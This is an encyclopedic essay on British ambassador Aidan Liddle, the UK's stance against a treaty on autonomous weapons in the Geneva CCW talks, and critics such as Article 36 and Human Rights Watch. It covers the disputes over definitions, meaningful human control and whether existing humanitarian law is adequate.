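# Aidan Liddle, the UK position on autonomous weapons, and its critics

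## Liddle, the Geneva talks and the two sides

Aidan Liddle is a British diplomat who was the United Kingdom's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from July 2018 until 2024. In that post he also took part in the international talks on autonomous weapons, which are, broadly, weapons that select and attack targets from sensor data without further human action after someone activates them. The UK opposed a new treaty on these weapons throughout his time in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted one, as did many governments, including Austria's.

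The two sides disagree about how to define the weapons, whether the existing law of war already secures human control over them, and whether talks in which any one state can block a decision will ever produce rules. Hardly any of the criticism mentions Liddle by name. The critics mostly addressed "the UK" or "the government", and much of what they objected to came from ministers, the Ministry of Defence or delegates who appear unnamed in the meeting lists.

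### The ambassador's job

Liddle read classics at Oxford, joined the Foreign Office in 2003 and served as deputy head of the British embassy in Stockholm, according to his official biography, *Aidan Liddle*. His successor, David Riley, was appointed in July 2024, according to Riley's page, *David Riley OBE*.

The Conference on Disarmament is a standing forum for negotiating arms treaties, but it has not produced one since the 1990s. Liddle defended it soon after he arrived, in *Disarmament in Geneva* (2018). He wrote that disarmament goes through long deadlocks, broken by political openings that negotiators cannot bring about. In the meantime, he argued, their job is to do the technical work that lets them move fast when an opening comes. "Patience is, after all, a diplomatic virtue," he added. He was writing about the Conference, and mentioned autonomous weapons only later in the post, in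 a list of his other priorities. His view is still relevant to the debate over autonomous weapons because the campaigners ran out of patience.

The talks on autonomous weapons take place in the same city under a different treaty, often with the same ambassadors attending. Liddle appears as head of a UK delegation of ten on the United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) for that year's two sessions. Six came from the defence side, including two lieutenant colonels and several scientists and strategy staff. The other four were Liddle, his deputy, an attaché and an intern. An ambassador in that role presents a position that departments in London have agreed, so members of Parliament who wanted it changed put their questions to ministers.

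### The convention and its expert group

The treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), opened for signature in 1981 and restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The five so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, pointed out in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the structure is flexible enough to take more. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore in principle become a sixth protocol. CCW states decide by consensus, which in practice means that no state objects.

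The subject moved through the CCW as follows.

- May 2013: Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, brought the Human Rights Council a report on "lethal autonomous robotics". Of the 24 states that discussed it the next day, all but the UK agreed on the need for further debate, an MP told the House of Commons that June. The speech is on Parallel Parliament (2013), a website that republishes parliamentary records.
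- November 2013: CCW states agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. Informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016.
- December 2016: The CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) with a formal mandate, according to the United Nations (2018). Its task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Despite the name, any CCW state can take part. The group began work in 2017.
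- 2018: The GGE's report included ten "possible guiding principles", which the Dutch peace organisation PAX summarised in *Convergence* (2019).
- 2019: The GGE added an eleventh principle. In November the CCW states endorsed the set and gave the group until the end of 2021 to recommend how to clarify and develop "aspects of the normative and operational framework".
- 2020: The pandemic interrupted the work. The CCW could not complete its cycle of meetings because of objections to holding them online, Liddle wrote in *Disarmament in 2021* (2021).
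- December 2021: The Sixth Review Conference extended the talks for ten days in 2022. The GGE was now to consider proposals and work out "possible measures" by consensus, as Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022* records.

None of these mandates told the group to negotiate a treaty. In *Struggling for meaning at the CCW*, Article 36, a small British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, mocked the 2019 wording and complained that it left room for initiatives "pointing in radically different directions". That is a fair description, and the vagueness presumably also allowed governments with incompatible aims to accept the wording.

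Liddle saw the next mandate as a step forward, from discussing principles to considering proposals. In his *Disarmament blog* (2022), he acknowledged that some delegations and civil society organisations had wanted to start negotiating a treaty immediately, but he thought the mandate challenged every camp to "put their ideas on the table".

### The UK's case

The UK made four main claims in these years: existing international humanitarian law is sufficient, the world therefore needs no new treaty on autonomous weapons, the CCW is the right place to discuss them, and the UK has no fully autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions.

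In November 2021, a minister told the House of Lords that humanitarian law provides "a robust principle-based framework" for regulating weapons, and that the UK and its partners were "unconvinced by the calls for a further binding instrument" (Parallel Parliament, 2021). The UK had been a little more guarded in October 2018. In its statement to that year's General Assembly, *UNGA 73 First Committee*, it opposed "a legal instrument or ban that would prejudice legitimate technological advances". Read strictly, that wording leaves room for an instrument that would not prejudice such advances, a qualification missing from the 2021 answer.

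The UK continued to make the claim about the forum after Liddle's tenure and the Conservative governments he served had ended. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister in the Labour government, called the CCW and its expert group "the appropriate forum" in a written answer available in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025). His reasons were that it is inclusive, expert and based on consensus.

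The UK used to say that it "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". UNA-UK, the United Nations Association in Britain, quotes this statement to point out that ministers later moved to less reassuring wording about "context appropriate human involvement", which became UK policy in 2022. How much the UK had promised in the earlier statement depends on what "fully autonomous" means, and the UK had its own definition.

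A government can accept some of these claims without accepting all of them. It can think the law adequate in substance and still want a treaty to spell out how it applies to a new kind of weapon. Richard Moyes of Article 36 saw an opportunity in this. In *From "pink eyed terminators" to a clear-eyed response* (2020), he argued that the UK's political stance against new rules obscured the useful detail on human control scattered through its own statements. He thought that material could be brought together as the basis of an approach many others would accept.

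### Liddle's speech and the Guiding Principles

Liddle made his clearest public statement on the subject in October 2019, in a speech to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. Most of the speech concerned the Arms Trade Treaty, landmines, cluster munitions and small arms, but three sentences dealt with the CCW. Liddle said in *UN General Assembly 74th Session, First Committee* that the UK considered the CCW "a vital arms control instrument" and welcomed the GGE's progress that year. He added that the UK looked forward to the formal endorsement of the Guiding Principles and was glad that the group's mandate would continue to 2021, but he did not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons.

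In the eleven principles he was welcoming, states affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. People and machines should interact in a way that ensures any use is lawful and takes account of the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command, and states must check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Developers should guard against hacking, theft by terrorist groups and proliferation, and assess risks from design to deployment. The last four principles are more political. States should consider how the technology might help uphold the law, should not speak of machines as if they were people, and should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomy. They also affirmed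 that the CCW offers "an appropriate framework" for dealing with the issue.

Moyes went through the principles paragraph by paragraph in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) and found mainly that they mostly repeat what nobody disputed. They affirm that humanitarian law applies, though no state had ever argued otherwise in the talks. They also repeat the duty to review new weapons, which comes from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the article after which Moyes's organisation is named. But the principles leave out human rights law, which matters whenever someone uses a weapon outside the conduct of hostilities, for instance in policing.

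His more interesting objection concerns responsibility. Suppose an army authorises a system with so much freedom of action that the commander who launches it cannot reasonably foresee what it will hit. The chain of command is intact and the commander is formally accountable, but it is hard to call the commander responsible for the outcome in any ordinary sense. The principles do not deal with this case. Moyes feared that armies would get used to such cases, with responsibility spread so thinly through the organisation that nobody held it. He thought a UK working paper and a more recent Australian one tended in this direction, because they treated the problem as a matter for a system of bureaucratic procedures "none of which actually answer the central questions".

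Moyes also criticised the principle about upholding the law, which he attributed mainly to the United States. He argued that nobody needs new technology to comply with the law, because a commander can always do so by calling off an attack. He accepted that the principle's supporters could reasonably say that some new weapons may put civilians at less risk than existing ones, but said this would oblige them to discuss the harm that existing weapons cause.

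Some of the commentary is favourable. Moyes thought the warning against treating machines as people was useful and applied it partly to his own side, arguing that campaigners who say a robot "cannot apply" the rule on proportionality forget that the rule binds humans. He also called the principle on human-machine interaction, which the GGE added in August 2019, useful but only a placeholder, since "operational context" might mean one particular operation or merely that the weapon will be at sea. Liddle, in his *Disarmament blog* (2019), cited the new principle and the group's two-year extension as a sign that "we are collectively making progress". Both men valued the principle but differed over how much it was worth after six years of talks.

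The charge that the principles were weak depends on what they were for. Moyes himself stressed that states adopted them as guidance for further work, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". His criticism therefore applies more strongly to France and Germany, which had repackaged them as a political declaration, than to Liddle, who welcomed them together with a mandate to continue.

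Few other statements on autonomous weapons carry Liddle's name. He published 29 blog posts between October 2018 and August 2022. Six have outer space in the title and none has autonomous weapons, though he mentions autonomous weapons briefly in several. His general speech to the First Committee in October 2022, *Strengthening the non-proliferation and disarmament system against growing global instability*, does not mention them. The UK spoke dozens of times in the GGE in 2021, but Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) identifies its speakers only as "Mr." or "Ms." The October 2018 statement against a ban also appeared without a speaker's name, though Liddle was in New York for the First Committee that month and may well have read it out. In the speeches and posts under his name, he reports the disagreement over a treaty but does not argue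 against one himself.

### The critics and the treaty they want

Stop Killer Robots, called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots for most of Liddle's term, is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations. Its members include Human Rights Watch and Article 36, whose delegates sat under its name at the 2019 sessions. UNA-UK is also a member and hosts the coordinator of the coalition's British branch.

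In March 2019, before Liddle welcomed the guiding principles, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told the GGE that principles, declarations, codes of conduct and compendiums of best practice "are not the answer". Speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, she said that many of the 90 states present wanted to negotiate a treaty and that a small group was holding them back. She also said she suspected military powers of using the talks to placate civil society while they invested in weapons with less and less human control, though she did not name the UK.

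Austria has done more than any other government to organise support for a treaty. By the end of 2021 its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, had called for new international law, as UNA-UK reported at the time. In April 2024 Austria convened what Article 36's *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons* describes as the largest international conference on the subject outside the UN. The UK's NATO allies Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands back a legally binding instrument, as does New Zealand, which shares intelligence with the UK in the Five Eyes group. In the CCW the UK has instead aligned itself with the United States and Australia. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, spoke of an "urgent need" for a binding instrument at the United Nations' *First Committee 16th meeting* (2022).

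The campaigners want a treaty centred on a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. "Meaningful human control" is Article 36's phrase, and it covers a person's understanding of what the weapon will do, their judgement about using it and their ability to step in. The treaty would prohibit systems that nobody can control in this sense and systems that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to rules on how armed forces may use them.

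Of the critics' demands, the ban on targeting people most clearly goes beyond existing law. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The UK's Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021) asked the government to oppose every weapon capable of targeting people autonomously, however well supervised. Human Rights Watch also supports the ban, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity among its reasons. It was still pressing for the ban in January 2026, when the GGE was working on the rolling text, a set of draft elements of an instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the first five paragraphs of the draft's section on prohibitions and obligations largely restate humanitarian law, and asked for prohibitions specific to these weapons. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) addressed another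 section, which listed measures for states to take "in addition to their legal obligations". It asked states to strike those words because the coalition wanted the measures to be legal obligations themselves.

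## What counts as an autonomous weapon

When Liddle arrived in Geneva in 2018, the UK was promising not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, a phrase the Ministry of Defence defined differently from most other governments.

### The Ministry's definition

The Ministry defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system can use that understanding and what it perceives around it to take suitable action to bring about a desired state. It can also choose between several courses of action without depending on human oversight and control. A soldier told to stop the enemy using a road can work out whether to block it, blow up a bridge or wait in ambush, and a machine would need a similar ability to meet the definition. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared the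 British definition with eleven others and judged its threshold "atypically high".

The wording appears in at least two Ministry documents: its doctrine on unmanned aircraft systems, which it updated slightly in 2017, shortly before the GGE first met, and Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming*, of May 2018. In the doctrine, the Ministry acknowledged that other states define the term differently, as Article 36 noted in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*.

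Article 36 set out its objection most fully in *Shifting definitions* (2018). By the Ministry's own account, no machine with this kind of understanding exists, and perhaps none ever will, so the government gives up nothing it could build by promising not to develop one. It can still develop weapons in which software repeatedly picks the targets, because the software's designers would never claim that it understands anyone's intent. Article 36 wrote that the promise "could appear progressive" without constraining the UK.

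The reasoning is sound as long as such machines cannot be built. Taddeo and Blanchard thought in 2022 that AI systems were very unlikely to gain the necessary abilities. That forecast looks much less reliable now that AI systems routinely take a broad instruction in plain language and work out the steps, so some systems may now meet the old definition. The objection still holds, because the weapons that worry Article 36 do not need these abilities.

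The 2018 concept note also allows a more charitable reading of the Ministry. It distinguishes three senses of autonomy. In the technical sense, even a simple mechanical device might count as autonomous. In the ethical or legal sense, autonomy implies agency, which no machine will have for the foreseeable future. In the relative sense, autonomy is how far a system can accomplish a particular task, which planners can weigh against direct human control. The note places the official definition in the ethical and legal category. "Not in the foreseeable future" is a sensible answer to whether a machine could be responsible for its actions, but the definition is much less useful as a guide to what the UK will and will not build, which is how ministers used it.

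### One weapon under six definitions

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. In a hypothetical case, an operator launches one towards a stretch of road. The drone carries a stored profile of an armoured vehicle's shape and heat signature. Twenty minutes later its sensors register a match and it dives. The operator could have called it off by radio at any point, but did not choose that particular vehicle and did not have to approve the strike.

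This weapon is not autonomous under the Ministry's definition, because it compares sensor data with a profile and does not understand why anyone wants the vehicle destroyed. The treaty that Human Rights Watch (2021) proposes would cover it, along with all other systems that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor inputs.

The UK has also endorsed a description that fits the munition. *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a proposal it submitted to the GGE with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States, refers to weapons that "can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further action by an operator once they have been switched on. The munition does all of this, at least if the vehicle has a crew. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 thought the word "lethal" unhelpful because death is a possible outcome of using a weapon, not a feature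 of it.

The table adds the French, Dutch and Red Cross definitions from Taddeo and Blanchard's collection.

| Source | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does the munition count? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2018 | It understands higher-level intent and decides on a course of action | No |
| France, 2016 | It has no human supervision and no link to the chain of command | No, because of the radio link |
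| Netherlands, 2017 | It selects and engages targets that match preset criteria, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | No, because the operator can call it off |
| International Committee of the Red Cross, 2016 | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |
| Six states including the UK, 2023 | Once activated, it can identify, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Yes |
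| Human Rights Watch, 2021 | It selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor inputs | Yes |

Like the UK, France set a high threshold, stating that the weapons it was defining "do not currently exist". But France and the Netherlands based their definitions on what people could still do once the weapon was in action, while the UK based its definition on what the machine understood. The Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises the US Congress, drew a similar contrast between the British definition and the American one, which is based on the role of the human operator.

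The 2023 wording is weaker evidence that the UK changed its mind than it first appears. It comes from the preamble, where the six governments described one kind of weapon that advances in AI might make possible, and the UK did not announce it as national policy. Still, in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in April 2023, Minor called it a working definition that the UK "has endorsed". She added that, apart from the word "lethal", it broadly matched the range of weapons that Article 36 wanted the law to cover. The UK and Article 36, one of its most persistent critics, had therefore come close to agreeing on the scope of the subject.

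Whether a weapon counts as autonomous is a separate question from whether it should be illegal. Under the treaty Article 36 wants, the munition could remain legal because it responds to a vehicle rather than a person, but only if its users understood it well enough and could limit where and for how long it searched.

The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts already class Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, as a lethal autonomous weapon. Its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous, and Israel has exported it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

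### "Clearly out of step"

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence found the Ministry's definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The committee thought the definition limited the UK's part in the international debate, weakened its claim to ethical leadership, and "hamstrings attempts to arrive at an internationally agreed definition". It asked the government to convene a panel of military and AI experts and to bring the wording into line with the rest of the world's within eight months. The peers also worried, as Article 36 highlighted in *Lords AI committee*, that muddled terms could lead a country into an "ill-considered drift" towards more autonomous weapons without a decision to acquire them.

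The UK government answered that June that the Ministry had no plans to change its definition because the GGE had not yet agreed on one. The UK would keep taking part in the group and try to reach agreement as early as possible. The Ministry gave the same reason in a later written answer, Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*.

The government had some reason to wait, since a new national definition might have lasted only until the GGE agreed on a different one. Article 36 itself wrote in July 2018 that it was "probably prudent" for the UK not to rush into a revision, and that officials would do better to spell out how much human control they considered necessary. But while it waited, the government kept the wording that the Lords had just identified as an obstacle to agreement, and gave the lack of agreement as its reason. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, called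 the government's reply "beyond disappointment" in a debate that November, published as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018). He accepted that important technical questions about definition remained, but thought the experts had had ample time.

In March 2019, UNA-UK said in the press that the UK was blocking progress, and the Ministry replied that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The reply showed the weakness of the UK position, because no country had any under the 2018 definition.

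### The refusal to adopt a new definition

By the end of 2023 the UK had dropped its unusual definition and had not replaced it. That December, a second House of Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, reported that having no definition made it harder for the UK to make policy and to take a full part in international talks. Other states had written flexible definitions that did not depend on a particular technology, and the committee could "see no good reason" why the UK could not do the same.

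The committee proposed two definitions. It defined "partially" autonomous systems as those with varying degrees of autonomy in critical functions such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets. For "fully" autonomous systems, it proposed the same wording the UK and its five partners had used in Geneva earlier that year. Under that wording, the loitering munition would be fully autonomous, and the UK's longstanding promise would rule it out.

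The UK had meanwhile developed a better argument against definitions than the one it gave in 2018. In a 2023 statement to the GGE, *Characterization of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems), it asked states to concentrate on "characterisation rather than definitions". The UK argued that AI can give many kinds of weapon some autonomy, so a definition risks "drawing arbitrary lines" unrelated to whether a weapon can be used lawfully. It wanted states to identify which characteristics make it harder or easier to comply with humanitarian law. Some would make a weapon impossible to use lawfully, while others would call for conditions on its use. The UK also warned against relying on qualities that technology would outpace "before the ink is dry".

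The point about arbitrary lines is a strong one. One variant of the munition, used over a crowded town, might give an operator three seconds to approve each target the software proposes. Another might strike without any approval, but only against warships in an area of open sea with no civilian traffic. Under the six-state wording, only the second is autonomous, although the first is probably more dangerous to civilians.

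This is a reason not to use a definition as the boundary between legal and illegal weapons. A definition can instead identify the weapons that a set of rules covers, and the rules can then determine which of them are legal. Article 36 uses its own definition in this way. The UK's approach needs something similar, since states can hardly discuss which characteristics of these weapons cause legal problems without some idea of which weapons they mean. The warning about technology is a good reason not to define the weapons by a particular technique or, as the Ministry once did, by a machine's ability to understand. It hardly applies to the six-state wording, which mentions no technique.

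The government explained its motives more candidly in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (February 2024). It said it did not then intend to adopt "an official or operative definition". It acknowledged that definitions help policymaking, but saw a strong tendency in the debate to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. The government called this "a threat to UK Defence interests" at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. It argued that adversaries would use legal instruments and international pressure to hold back responsible countries while pursuing unsafe weapons themselves.

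*Proceed in Harmony*, a response from the British campaign group Drone Wars, treated this passage as the real reason for the refusal and mocked its apparent suggestion that a definition would leave the UK more exposed to Russian military action. The mockery is a little unfair, because the government feared a treaty that would restrain the UK and that Russia would ignore. A government that opposes a treaty also has an understandable reason not to help define the weapons it would cover.

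But a definition would not necessarily lead to a treaty. The United States has had an official definition since 2012 and has still resisted a treaty. The treaty's supporters also don't need to wait for the UK to supply a definition, because they already have several to choose from, including wording that the UK co-signed.

The response also contains a stronger objection, which is that the committee's definition covers systems that "can" select and engage targets unaided, even if their users never allow them to. Suppose that the munition has a setting that requires human approval for every strike, and that the armed forces never turn it off. The munition would still fall under the definition, because its software could attack without approval. Campaigners might then demand a ban on it because of what the government called "underlying system potential". This is a real drafting problem, though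 the committee was not proposing a ban, as the government acknowledged. States could deal with much of it by defining the weapons by how forces use them. Minor's definition comes closer to this than the committee's, because it covers systems that "use sensors to determine where and when force will occur", with no person specifically setting the place or time.

Peers disagreed about the response when they debated it in April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons*. The defence minister, the Earl of Minto, argued that humanitarian law already governs the weapons, so defining them "will not strengthen their lawful use". Lord Stevens thought regulating AI as a separate class of weapon would be a category mistake, because AI is a range of general-purpose technologies. His view is close to the UK's argument in Geneva, but the committee's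 definition of a fully autonomous weapon does not mention AI. Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, still believed that a "future-proofed definition" was possible. Lord Browne compared regulating the weapons without even a provisional definition to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret.

In the same debate (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024), Minto repeated the promise that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The promise was harder to assess than in 2018 because the UK no longer had a definition. Critics could at least work out that the promise excluded almost nothing under the old definition, but now they cannot tell whether it rules out the loitering munition. It would if "fully autonomous" means what the UK and its partners described in 2023, but the government had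 just declined to adopt that wording.

The Labour government, in office since July 2024, does not appear to have adopted a definition. When an MP asked in June 2025 whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate, Luke Pollard, then the armed forces minister, pointed to compliance with humanitarian law, according to Westminster Brief. It is also unclear whether the UK accepts how the GGE's rolling text characterises the weapons. More than 70 states now back that text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

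Definitions matter less in Geneva than they did when Liddle arrived. Article 36 (2021) reported that the discussion had settled around "a broad concept of autonomous weapons", some to be prohibited and the rest regulated. Article 36 (2025) listed two major elements missing from the rolling text: a clear requirement that users adequately understand a system and its likely effects, and a serious treatment of weapons that target people. It did not list the definition as a missing element.

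## Human control and whether existing law is enough

The UK and Article 36 both think people must control autonomous weapons, and for several years they described that control in similar terms. They disagree about whether existing law ensures it.

### Meaningful human control

In a background paper for the CCW's expert meeting of April 2016, Article 36 based the need for "meaningful human control" on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. The word "meaningful" marks a threshold that states still have to work out. Critics called the word vague, and Article 36 replied that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states agreed on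 what the control consists of.

The full phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and the word "attacks" ties it to humanitarian law. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan or decide on an attack must verify that the target is military, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and call off the attack if necessary. Article 36 argued that a machine cannot take over these duties, however capable it is, because the law assigns them to people.

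One attack can include several strikes, and Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would broaden the concept of an attack until the legal judgement meant very little. A commander who sends a loitering munition to watch one stretch of road for twenty minutes can form a fair idea of who will be there. If the commander instead releases fifty over a province for a week and calls the whole operation one attack, the legal judgement made at the start covers so many unknown events that it does little to protect civilians.

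Article 36 proposed four elements of control:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The weapon responds as expected, seldom fails, and its users can understand how it works.
- **Accurate information.** Users know what the commander wants to achieve and avoid, what kinds of object will trigger the weapon, how it applies force, and whether civilians are nearby.
- **Timely judgement and action.** A person activates the weapon on the basis of current information, and can intervene if it operates for long.
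- **Accountability.** This extends beyond the commander to the wider system that produces and maintains the technology and supplies the information.

Control in this sense is a matter of degree. In any given environment, a larger search area or a longer running time makes the outcome harder to predict. But a large area of open sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land. The list does not require a person to approve every strike.

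### What the UK told the CCW

Moyes found much the same ideas when he reviewed the UK's CCW papers in March 2020. The UK held that people can exercise control in advance, by limiting a weapon's target profiles, where and how long it operates, and how many times it can apply force. It wanted design and training to make systems "explicable" to their operators, and it accepted that different settings call for different limits.

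The UK put more emphasis than Article 36 on a weapon's whole life. It set out this "lifecycle" approach in working papers in 2018 and 2020, and returned to it in its *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, submitted in 2024. Under this approach, people exercise control when they write the specification, divide tasks between human and machine, test the weapon and train its users, as well as when they launch it. The UK insisted that this does not shift accountability to developers. It said their job is to supply something a commander can rely on, and that operators and commanders are accountable once the weapon is in use.

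Moyes saw this material as a basis for common rules, but he also used it to challenge the UK's legal position. The UK cited disagreement among states as a sign that new law was impossible. But if the UK believes a commander must set limits on time and place, and other states do not, existing law is less clear than the UK claims. The UK could answer that those states misread the law, but without an agreed text it has little to support that answer except its own reading.

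Later in 2020 the UK submitted an expert paper on "the human role in autonomous warfare", noting that it was not formal policy. The paper gave responsibility and human dignity as reasons for keeping people in control. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed this in a letter to the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, that November (Article 36, *Letter to the UK government*, 2020). But the campaign worried that the UK's approach would concentrate control in research and development. It wanted obligations that apply on the battlefield, including limits on location, duration and targets. The concern is reasonable, since a commander can launch a thoroughly tested weapon over the wrong place.

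They also asked what evidence the UK had that automating parts of targeting would benefit civilians, and what examples of good practice it could offer from sensor-based weapons already in use. Finally, they asked whether policy had changed, because General Sir Nick Carter, the head of the armed forces, had told Sky News that a future army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots.

The Ministry of Defence (2021) replied on 4 January that policy had not changed. It said that UK weapons would always be under human control and that none would be "capable of attacking targets without this". It argued that a treaty that hampered legitimate technology would be "counterproductive", because such technology could help armed forces comply with the law and so protect people outside the fighting. It recommended exchanging good practice at each stage of a weapon's life but gave no examples, and it offered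 no evidence for the humanitarian benefits it claimed.

### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

By the end of 2021 ministers had begun to promise "context-appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force. In *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021), campaigners said they were "alarmed" by what looked like a weaker commitment, and asked whether a human would always be "in the loop".

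The phrase became policy in 2022, in an annex to *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a paper published alongside the Defence AI Strategy. The government said weapons that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement would be unacceptable. It also promised that human authority, responsibility and accountability would always be present when its military used force.

In UK Stop Killer Robots' *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, campaigners called this significant. The government had accepted that limits were needed and that ethics as well as law should help to set them. It had also stopped using its old definition of autonomy. But it had not explained how to judge whether involvement is appropriate, and the campaigners said the phrase "could mean almost anything". They also noted that the government did not mention limits on time and area, or users' understanding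 of target profiles. These omissions are odd because Moyes had found such limits in the UK's own CCW papers two years earlier.

Ministers gave a little more detail when members of the Lords questioned them. The policy paper had warned that human supervision could sometimes be an unnecessary constraint on a weapon's performance. According to UNA-UK's *UK Stop Killer Robots*, the government explained that people can also exercise control "through the setting of a system's operational parameters", and mentioned missile defence. UNA-UK agreed in principle but wanted to know what the limits were. The government did not yet have an answer in September 2022, when a minister wrote that officials were still exploring how to deliver the policy, including "further elaboration" of the concept (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

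Minor tried to make the answer more specific in her evidence to the Lords in April 2023. She listed twelve questions, which Article 36 had first published in 2019. She asked whether the UK would accept a weapon whose target profile can change after activation without a person certifying the change, or one whose users know what they want to hit but not which physical characteristics the software, trained by machine learning, will match. She also asked whether users should set the maximum number of strikes in an attack, and whether they should avoid a weapon that responds to both civilian and military objects where the two are mixed. Parliament would have learned more from a yes or no to any of these questions than it did from the phrase.

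In its 2024 submission to the UN, the UK went further than its 2022 policy by saying that context-appropriate involvement "must result in meaningful human control" sufficient to satisfy UK policy, ethical principles and the law. The UK had adopted the critics' phrase, but it would still decide for itself how much control is enough. It also still promised not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, which it defined as those that lack context-appropriate involvement or fall outside human responsibility. The strength of that promise therefore depends on what counts as context-appropriate involvement.

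There is a good case for a flexible standard. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a commander planning a strike on a town usually has longer and puts far more civilians at risk. One rule for both would be too strict at sea or too lax in the town. A flexible standard can still include a minimum that applies everywhere, such as a requirement that users understand what will trigger the weapon. Minor's questions were largely about that minimum.

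### The argument over existing law

The UK argues that there is "no gap" in humanitarian law on autonomy, because the law's principles do not depend on any particular technology. A commander may not attack indiscriminately, whatever the weapon. States must review new weapons for legality and make legal advisers available to commanders. The UK adds that autonomous systems could improve compliance by giving commanders better and faster information.

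This argument relies heavily on weapons reviews. In the UK, serving military lawyers at the Ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre conduct them, and the results inform the instructions for using each weapon. Article 36 objected in *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* that this leaves the decisions to the states that want to acquire the weapons. UNA-UK added that the reviews are not transparent. Article 36 also argued in its 2016 paper that if autonomous weapons encourage armies to treat ever larger operations as one attack, they weaken the tests that reviewers apply.

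In a briefing paper for the December 2021 Review Conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) relied on three parts of humanitarian law to make the fullest case that existing law falls short.

The rule of distinction requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians, and to spare combatants who are wounded or surrendering. Many combatants wear no uniform, so recognising them can depend on behaviour, tone of voice or local custom. Human Rights Watch argued that machines cannot interpret these cues as people can.

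Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison. It takes judgement at the moment of attack, and a small change in the facts can change the answer. Human Rights Watch thought nobody could program a machine for every situation it might meet.

When no treaty specifically covers a situation, the Martens Clause keeps people under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that people have always made the decisions to use force, that machines have no compassion, and that public opposition to autonomous weapons is widespread.

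Parts of this depend on what machines can do. The point about programming in advance fits older software better than current AI models, which learn from examples and can handle situations nobody has listed for them. That does not make these models reliable in combat, but it does make it risky to base a permanent rule on what machines cannot do. Article 36's argument is stronger because it concerns who must make the legal judgement, whatever the machine's abilities.

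The UK could also reply that existing law already forbids using a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants where civilians are present, and that the Martens Clause is itself part of existing law. Human Rights Watch answered this argument with two precedents. Governments disagreed in the 1990s about whether using blinding lasers was lawful, then banned them in a 1995 CCW protocol. Some governments thought existing law could deal with cluster munitions, but others adopted a treaty against them in 2008. In both cases, Human Rights Watch argued, new law replaced an argument about general principles with a clear rule.

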